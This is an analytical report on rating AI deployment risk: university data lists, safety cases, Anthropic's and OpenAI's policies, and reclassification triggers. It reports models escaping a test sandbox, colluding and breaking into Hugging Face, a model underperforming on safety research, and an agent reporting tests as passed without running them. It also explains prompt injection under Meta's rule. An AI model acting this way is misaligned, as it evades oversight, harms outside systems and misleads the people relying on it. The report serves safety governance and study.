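Many staff will look up whether they may paste a document into Claude, though most will never read a classification framework. Universities answer that question with lists of the data classes each tool may receive. Smith College, for example, allows restricted and public data in Google's Gemini but only public data in Adobe's image generator. Putting confidential data into any AI tool there requires an exception from the chief information officer or the college's lawyers.

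These lists mostly rate the route by which data reach a model. Stanford University IT's *High-Risk Data & AI* describes the approach to Claude as "Classification by feature, not by product". Stanford University IT's *Approved AI Services* lets staff use Claude in the university's chat application, or as the coding tool Claude Code, with High Risk data other than health information. Through the university's API gateway, they may use it with health information as well. People who use the gateway write their own programs, so they have more control over what the model does than chat users have. Stanford still approves the gateway for more sensitive data, presumably because the list concerns where the data go and who can keep them.

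Dartmouth makes a similar distinction inside a single chat application. After a security review, staff may use the most sensitive class of data with models that run on the college's own machines, but not with commercial cloud models. Claude's chat service is available there for all but the most sensitive class, while its API is still under security review.

Institutions can also rate the same model very differently. University of Alaska's *AI Tool Guidance* (2025) advises caution with the Chinese model DeepSeek even for public data and prohibits it for regulated data such as health records. Stanford approves DeepSeek for health information through its gateway. Much of the difference is probably because Alaska's entry covers the DeepSeek product, whereas Stanford's covers a service that the university manages.

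Lists go out of date quickly. According to *Stanford's LLM API Tools* (2026), a guide from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, the gateway was approved only for Low and Moderate Risk data in March 2026. The current list goes two steps further. Stanford's pages also disagree about Microsoft's free Copilot Chat. The older guidance limits it to Low and Moderate Risk data, while the list clears it for health information. An employee who finds the wrong page first could break a rule or needlessly go without a tool.

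Stanford's framework uses the list and the levels together to decide how much review a system needs. If a department builds on an approved tool, a Low or Moderate system can go live without outside review. If the supplier is not approved, even a Low system needs a Data Risk Assessment. But clearance for data gives little indication of which actions a tool may take. Claude Code's entry specifies which records it may see, yet the same tool could propose a change to a program or deploy one. University of Chicago's *Approved and Restricted AI Tools* warns staff that approved tools still carry risk and that not all data is safe to enter into them.

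### Singapore's risk factors and Meta's rule

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, assesses the risk of each use but prescribes no risk levels. It treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can write or only read, and whether its actions can be undone. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted content, and reliance on a vendor whose product the organisation cannot inspect.

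IMDA separates what an agent can do from how freely it can decide to act. A software agent that may search and read any file without asking has few powers but a lot of autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that may browse the web and edit files but needs a person to approve each step. Stanford combines powers and autonomy in a single level, which is simpler but doesn't show which of them needs attention.

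Organisations have to turn these factors into levels themselves. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did so for its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the lowest tier, about 60 per cent of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

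Some governments are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other cyber agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out every use in Stanford's High level. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* permits more uses, but recommends that agents start with read-only access where possible and that users see a label such as "draft only".

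Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is narrower and easier to apply. It addresses prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email from a stranger, contains instructions that the agent then follows. Meta identifies three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

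An agent may have two of these in one session without supervision. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or they must pass some other reliable check. An email assistant that reads messages from anyone, searches the whole inbox and sends replies has all three, so a malicious message could make it forward private correspondence. Meta would require a person to approve the replies, or restrict the agent to trusted senders.

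The rule does not depend on how capable the model is, and a developer can apply it in a minute. But it permits some uses that other schemes prohibit. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent may change production systems with little human intervention because Meta filters what it reads by author. Dayos keeps its agent away from such work. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and PocketOS suffered from both. Its agent could reach sensitive systems and change them, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that an outsider's text misled it, so on those facts the agent would have satisfied the rule.

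### One model with three sets of permissions

Suppose a university runs its own student billing software and wants to use one approved model for three jobs.

It first lets staff use the model to summarise the university's published billing policies. This use is Low under Stanford's criteria because the policies are Low Risk data, the model can only read them, and a bad summary is easy to discard. An employee who runs the model under their own account has an individual agent, so the duties are the checklist, basic training, single sign-on and continuous reassessment. If the employee switches to summarising students' accounts, the rating rises to at least Moderate, although the model and its tools are the same.

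Next, the model drafts changes to the billing software. It works under a service account, reads the code and a sample of billing records, runs tests in a sandbox and proposes a repair. A programmer decides whether to accept the repair. This is limited use of tools within a defined workflow, so it fits Moderate best. The department must now test the model's accuracy, monitor its work, explain its limitations and name someone to deal with problems. As an internal workflow agent, the model also needs narrow credentials and a full log. The department can still approve this use itself.

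Finally, the department lets the model deploy its changes without review. A faulty change could now charge thousands of students the wrong amount or erase records before anyone has looked at it. The use meets every High criterion, so the department needs a Data Risk Assessment, the data owner's involvement, an annual review, a kill switch and human oversight.

That last duty conflicts with the use itself. Stanford University IT also advises departments never to let an agent deploy to production without review. If the department follows that advice, a programmer must once again check each change, and the third use becomes much like the second. A High rating here is more a reason to redesign the job than a licence with conditions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) sets the same limit in its example of a coding agent, which may inspect code, run approved tests and propose a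 fix, but may not merge the fix into the product.

### Combining the two ratings

An organisation does not have to choose between rating the model and rating the use. Suppose it puts both on one scale, with 1 for Low, 2 for Moderate and 3 for High. *C* is the model's capability rating, based on its developer's tests, and *U* is the permission rating of the use. A simple illustrative rule sets the level *L* at whichever is higher:

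*L* = max(*C*, *U*)

Stanford University IT already treats data this way, since a mixture takes the highest class of anything in it.

If an organisation uses a model to summarise published policies, and the model's developer considers it highly capable at hacking, then *C* is 3, *U* is 1 and *L* is 3. A use rating alone would let any employee set this up with a checklist, while the combined rule requires human oversight and a yearly review. Those requirements may be sensible for a developer running an unfiltered model inside its own network, but they look excessive for a buyer whose version has the vendor's safeguards and no tools.

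Suppose a small model that is below every capability threshold is allowed to deploy billing changes without review. Here *C* is 1, *U* is 3 and *L* is again 3. A capability rating alone would place no special conditions on the model, though it could damage the billing records as much as a far stronger model could, and might well make more mistakes.

The rule has a drawback for buyers of the best models. If GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating for cybersecurity puts *C* at 3, every use of that model is rated 3. Tidying emails would then require the same review as running payroll, which defeats much of the purpose of rating uses. An organisation could avoid this by keeping the two numbers separate, with different safeguards for each. For example, a high *C* could require network isolation, and a high *U* could require human approval.

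Taking the higher number also ignores how the ratings interact. A model with moderate hacking skill and moderate network access gets a 2, even if the combination is more dangerous than a 2 would indicate. A grid with a separate judgement for each of the nine combinations could account for this, but someone would have to make and justify all nine judgements.

### Dangers in the model itself

The main objection to rating the use alone is that a capable enough model may reach more than its permissions allow. OpenAI's exception for hacking in its rules on internal use reflects the same worry. Stanford's framework would not cover a test that involves none of a university's sensitive or administrative records, yet an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

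Models with identical permissions can also behave very differently, as Gupta and colleagues found when they gave tools to five models. Classifying by use would give the best and worst of those models the same rating. A model with modest permissions can also do harm by working badly on purpose. GPT-6 Astra did less of its assigned work when the task was safety research, and a coding model that only drafts changes could do something similar without exceeding its permissions.

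Defenders reply that good limits work whether or not the model cooperates. OpenAI advises companies to set controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, and to judge a deployment by the worst thing the agent can complete before someone else has to decide. A billing database that blocks deletions from the agent's account will block them whether the agent is careless, deceived or hostile. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to written instructions, which a model may ignore. Because a model cannot misuse a tool it does not have, such limits are a good way for a buyer to deal with the differences that Gupta and colleagues found.

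The answer is weaker where the limit is a human reviewer. IMDA warns that people come to trust a system that has usually been right, and a reviewer who has approved fifty sound changes may not read the next one closely. The protection from review then depends partly on the model, because subtle errors are easier to miss.

It is weaker still against a model that is very good at hacking, such as one at OpenAI's Critical level, because access controls are software and can have flaws. A buyer can rely on the permission rating only if the model is unlikely to defeat the controls behind it, and usually has to take the developer's word for that. Stanford's framework only partly accounts for changes in a model's skill. Switching to a materially different model triggers reclassification, but none of the criteria for the three levels covers skill, so a department could replace a weak model with a much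 stronger one, classify the system again and arrive at the same level.

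## The view that each deployment needs its own argued case

A capability rating leaves out how people use a model, and a permission rating leaves out how skilled it is. Some developers now put more weight on a written argument for each significant model or use. The developer explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and senior people judge whether the explanation is sound.

The written case for a deployment is called a safety case, and Google already requires one before some internal uses. It has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to extend them to the most capable AI models.

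### The case for a written argument

Classification levels group very different dangers together. Under Stanford's criteria, a tool that searches health records and an agent that can erase the payroll database are both High. The search tool mainly needs protection against leaks, while the payroll agent needs backups and a person to approve its actions. A case written for one of these systems can focus on the harm that system could do.

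Thresholds stop being useful when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed them, as Anthropic found with its tests for weapons and research ability. A developer can still argue from other evidence. For example, if it does not know whether a model is skilled enough to sabotage its successor, it can show that the model has no way to alter the successor's training data, which is useful evidence either way.

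A written case also exposes its assumptions, so a sceptical colleague can challenge them. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions under which it will work. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too narrow, and designers have to answer for things they cannot control if it is too wide.

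Long doubts that these methods transfer easily to advanced AI, because applying them soon raises unsolved scientific questions. For example, an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold can change the system after reviewers have approved the case for it, so either the case has to cover every version the agent might produce or the agent has to be blocked from making such changes.

Good cases take a lot of expert time, so this approach suits a developer with a few powerful models better than a university with hundreds of small uses.

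### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. The company no longer lists in advance the controls that future models will need, a practice it found "overly rigid". It still uses the name ASL-3 for safeguards it already has, and it promises to keep those safeguards or stronger ones.

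The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has four thresholds, and at each one Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that they have contained the danger. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third applies when an organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have broad access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. Whether a model meets this threshold depends on how people use it as well as what it can do, and Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies.

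The fourth threshold is automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if models ordinarily improve ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

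Anthropic sets out some of its plans for meeting these standards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Some of the goals are specific enough for outsiders to judge. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

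The argument itself appears in a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each danger, the company sets out:

- how the harm could come about;
- what tests and other evidence show about the models' abilities and behaviour;
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work;
- how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic must also explain where its practice has departed from the previous report, and look again at decisions to deploy models internally between reports.

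A risk report covers every publicly deployed model. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic finds that an internal model's risks exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Releasing a significantly more capable model also requires a new analysis.

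The 30 days start from Anthropic's finding, not the first day of use, so staff may be using a model well before outsiders can read about it. Anthropic does have a separate review before internal deployment, which it describes in its August report.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, approve each risk report and any plans that depend on it. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

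Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the published version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, since the filing concerns the company's direction and the judgement concerns a single model. But the rule on outside review refers to models, so it is unclear whether the statement in the filing makes a review compulsory.

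### How one risk report argues its case

In the misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues for eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model behaved badly only in certain contexts.

Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment tests. Its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and its review of how it trained these particular models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

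None of the four lines of support justifies the conclusion alone, but together they could, provided they do not share a weakness. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could weaken more than one line, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

Claim 3 matters a great deal because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the claim is false. Because the report gives the claim's four supports instead of just a rating of High or Moderate, a reader who disagrees can challenge them directly.

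### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply the idea to training, before a model is ready to deploy. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It would like its documentation to reach that standard, but admits that the complexity that comes with new levels of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. For now it asks for structured documentation while it works on a framework to codify the practice.

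According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the documentation has to cover training, containment and monitoring. The training team should check its data and graders so that the model does not learn to cheat. It should also harden the sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and run monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour. Approval then works as follows:

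1. The training team writes the case.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

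A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline. Leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for. The company could then find the affected work and undo the damage if such a model had graded answers or written training data for its successor.

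The individual vetoes make this process stricter than Anthropic's, at least as written. OpenAI had begun to implement the recommendations but expected to keep changing them. The recommendations focus on training runs, so they offer less guidance on whether staff may connect a finished model to the company's access-control system, for example.

The dissent report will work only if employees feel free to write a harsh one. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI maintains the firings were not about safety concerns.

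### A template for internal-use reports

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives companies that use their own models a single reporting format that would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them.

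Its analysis combines three risk factors with two threat vectors, or routes to harm, one of which is insiders. Harm requires all three factors and at least one vector, much as a criminal suspect needs means, motive and opportunity. A developer can therefore make its case by showing that any one factor is missing. The guide lists key indicators for each of the six combinations of factor and vector. A company would give most of the insider indicators to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help a disloyal employee.

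Whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, it should write a new report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. To limit the work, the report can usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model.

This ties the report to deployment more closely than Anthropic's rule does. Anthropic staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and a 30-day allowance could take up most of such a period. But a developer that must finish a report before anyone uses the model has less experience to include in it. The guide also supports regular reporting, so later reports could draw on what happened in use.

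### A case for one coding agent

A much smaller case might be enough for the agent that repairs a company's nightly billing job through a gateway. The details here are invented, but they show the parts such a case needs.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named model reads the billing code and test data, and proposes repairs through the gateway. |
| Claim | The agent is very unlikely to cause wrong charges that reach customers. |
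| Evidence | The agent's account cannot deploy code or edit the agent's own instructions, and the platform team has tested both limits. Programmers caught all 60 faults that the team had planted in proposed repairs. |
| Weakest assumption | Programmers would spot a harmful change written by the model as reliably as they spotted the planted faults. |
| Withdrawal | The company suspends the agent if a programmer approves a planted fault in a later test. |

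Programmers who miss 5 per cent of planted faults would still catch 20 out of 20 more than a third of the time, so a perfect score on a test of that size would prove little. They would catch 60 out of 60 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so catching all 60 is fairly good evidence that they miss fewer than one in twenty.

That figure applies only to faults like the planted ones. A capable model might make subtler mistakes, and a model working badly on purpose might hide its faults. The company could improve the test by asking another model to write the faults, but the assumption would probably remain the weakest part of the case. Stating it openly gives the head of billing a specific reason to refuse, or to limit the agent to code that cannot change an amount.

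### Fixed commitments or flexible judgement

A company that badly wants to use a model can usually write an argument that satisfies itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes this criticism of Anthropic, which promises a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Fixed levels were supposed to constrain the company, because if a safeguard later proved expensive, Anthropic would have to build it anyway or admit that it had not. METR, an independent evaluator, judged that the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, which is some evidence that self-assessment tends to be too optimistic.

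The critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3 withdrew that unconditional commitment. According to thezvi, many people had relied on such promises when making important decisions.

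Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and amending it did not break its rules. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing has serious drawbacks, and competition from less careful developers was a foreseeable one in 2023. The criticism is fair to that extent, but thezvi goes too far in concluding that nothing in version 3 is a commitment. Anthropic still binds itself to a reporting schedule and to at least its current weapons safeguards. It can amend those too, with the board's approval, but that was also true of the old levels.

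Anthropic argues in its defence that a safety rule can backfire when only one company follows it. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It does promise to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument for safety, or if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards that it does not match.

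Those promises don't cover what thezvi considers the most likely case, a close rival with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could then go ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the existing risk. If that argument played a major role, Anthropic would need approval from the board and the trust, but they would have no fixed standard for refusing.

Events in 2026 suggest that some restraint is possible without an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its work in August. Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

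These limited steps do not refute the argument against one company halting development for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants the industry to slow down, but he still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Flexible judgement can evidently lead to caution as well as to going ahead. But a pause in general release need not limit what a company's own staff do with a model. Anthropic seems aware of the wider problem. In its October roadmap, it planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

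A company can let the argument vary between deployments and still require the same procedure each time. It could, for example, forbid internal use until someone outside the project has tried to refute the case, and give that person the power to delay approval. OpenAI has a similar rule for alerts. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline, the training run stops, however persuasive the safety case was.

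## What should move a model to another level

A safety case, like a rating, describes a system as it was when somebody examined it. The case for the billing agent depends on the agent's account being unable to deploy code. If an administrator gives that account permission to deploy code a month later to solve some other problem, the case is out of date, and perhaps nobody will notice.

Reclassification means moving a model or system to a different level after a change in it, its use or the evidence about it. People who rate models, people who rate uses and people who write safety cases disagree most about what should trigger reclassification, because they watch for different events.

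### Seven triggers

| Trigger | Who relies on it most | When it comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Those who rate the model | Usually before wide use | Testers may not draw out the full ability |
| New tools or permissions | Those who rate the use | Before the change takes effect | Takes no account of growing skill |
| Longer unsupervised runs | Those who rate the use | Before the change takes effect | Can look like a minor setting |
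| Observed misbehaviour | Those who write safety cases | During use | Somebody has to see it and recognise it |
| Incident | Those who write safety cases, though the others react too | After the harm | Too late for the first victim |
| Forecast | Those who rate the model, and Anthropic under its newer policy | Before the ability exists | Outsiders can seldom check it |
| Calendar | Those who write safety cases, and Stanford for its High systems | On fixed dates | Misses changes between the dates |

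The approaches can disagree about the same change. If a company replaces the model in its billing agent with a much stronger one and leaves the permissions alone, the capability rating may go up while the permission rating stays the same. If the company instead keeps the model and lets it deploy its own repairs, only the permission rating goes up. If a programmer discovers that the agent has been reporting tests as passed without running them, neither rating has to change, because the agent has the same skill and access as before. But the safety case is weaker, since the programmers who approve repairs had relied on those reports.

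Somebody has to grant a model new permissions, so a company can act before they take effect. Test results often arrive in time to act on too, but they are becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the evaluator METR, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A fixed review date makes people look for problems even when nothing seems wrong. When Anthropic published its scheduled risk report in August 2026, two of its four risk ratings had gone up, though neither was above "low", according to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One rose after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter, which it had not noticed earlier. The gap lasted longer than the six months that may pass between reports, so regular reviews do not guarantee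 that anyone finds a fault at the first opportunity.

### Astra's move to Critical

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal test results and from experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day. It restricted Astra's network and tool access, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

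Several kinds of evidence moved the rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for software flaws that are already public. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

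Those tests mainly concern known flaws, while the Critical level concerns unknown ones, so the experts' work is more relevant to it. The experts had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to do this for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes only a few. A model that can defeat a modern browser could plausibly defeat many other systems, but OpenAI had to make that judgement without a conclusive test.

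Under a "cannot rule out" standard, stricter controls apply until somebody shows that the model doesn't need them. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which Astra would have kept its old controls until 1 September, when OpenAI had shown that the model was dangerous. Astra instead came under the stricter controls 26 days earlier, and OpenAI continued some of its training and testing during that time. Anthropic's 2024 policy placed the burden the same way, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

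OpenAI made most of the practical changes while the finding was still provisional. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had strengthened its safeguards and judged them good enough for release. Two days later it released Astra with limits on the model's most advanced hacking functions. A company that waited for certainty would have had to do that work after the danger was established.

However, the phrase has no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone can strictly rule out anything about a large model, so a company must decide how small a chance counts as ruled out. OpenAI gives no figure in its announcements. Another company could use the same words and wait for much stronger evidence before acting.

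### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had left off the safeguards that protect its products. Most of the activity came from a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also took part, but Astra did not. OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first disclosure that it had never intended to release the research model.

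The warning signs went back to the spring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team sees an agent behaving in unauthorised ways, including reaching the internet.
- **5 July:** after an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It repairs the affected systems and resumes its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** agents regain internet access, and over the following days they break into Hugging Face.
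- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it.
- **19 July:** an alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, which links the two companies' problems a day later.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its part.

The intruding agents obtained some private data and several credentials. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

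*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A higher test score would therefore probably not have prevented it. OpenAI had no rule requiring safeguards during testing when a model scored high.

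OpenAI's monitoring did not cover a hacking test on a research model, even though the test gave the models few restraints and a reason to attack something. The Preparedness Framework had a similar gap, because OpenAI requires most safeguards for High models only before deployment. A High model that nobody planned to deploy could therefore undergo a dangerous test with few safeguards beyond security controls.

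OpenAI also missed a chance to reclassify the model based on its behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw models leaving their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the earlier activity meant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, even after the breach the company at first saw it mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

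The label determines what people do next. Engineers can repair a software fault and start again, but if the fault lies in the model's behaviour, the same model may look for another way out of the repaired environment, as happened within days of the July repairs. So after every security fault involving an agent, staff need to ask whether the agent's rating still holds, even when the repair looks complete.

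OpenAI has since closed much of the gap. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company estimates that its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But it improved them using what it learned from its investigation, so they might do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

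More than one company had this gap. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### Anthropic's forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This went further than OpenAI's finding on Astra, which concerned a suspected ability in a model that OpenAI could test.

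Anthropic had changed its position quickly. Zinner compares three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. The third version contained the declaration and dropped a statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

Those admissions are the best argument for using forecasts. Benchmark trends, like OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement, show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. A forecast lets the company start work on logs, access limits and other safeguards before the benchmarks show the acceleration.

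Observation did not give a clear answer either. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen a private version of the report, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

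*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated a speed-up of about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. A company that insisted on observing the doubling could keep arguing about the measurement while the models improved.

Forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions included forecasts for future models. The prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. A company selling shares may also have reasons to predict fast progress, although this prediction is awkward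 for Anthropic because its policy attaches plans and duties to the threshold.

The declaration had few visible consequences at first. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. A forecast is more useful as a trigger when the company has decided in advance what it will do in response. The forecast should also state the expected measurement and the date, so that others can later check it.

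Forecasts are a better reason to tighten precautions than to relax them. A company that wrongly predicts a dangerous ability has prepared too early, but one that relaxes its tests because it wrongly predicts a model will stay below a threshold may never notice the error.

### Changes that leave the name and weights alone

Many changes to an agent don't involve training a new model, which makes them easier for developers to miss. When somebody connects a tool, adds memory or raises a time limit, the system can do things it could not do before, even though the model's name and weights stay the same.

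Small improvements can have large effects on long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete a job of 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If a tool for checking its own work raises its success rate per step to 99.9 per cent, it will complete the job about 90 per cent of the time. On a test of single steps, its score would rise by only 0.9 percentage points.

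Memory has a less obvious effect. An agent that can keep notes between sessions, instead of starting again each day, can resume a plan that a reviewer interrupted, and a misleading document it read once may keep influencing its work.

More time gives an agent more chances to succeed and more chances to try something it shouldn't. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that reasoned at very great length about their tasks were responsible for most of the activity. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. A tighter limit on effort would presumably have ended many of those attempts sooner. The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they shared what they found and achieved more than any one of them could have alone, even though no one had approved a new ability.

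The scaffold can change behaviour just as sharply. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A team that removes that scaffold for an internal project may therefore be using a much riskier system than customers use.

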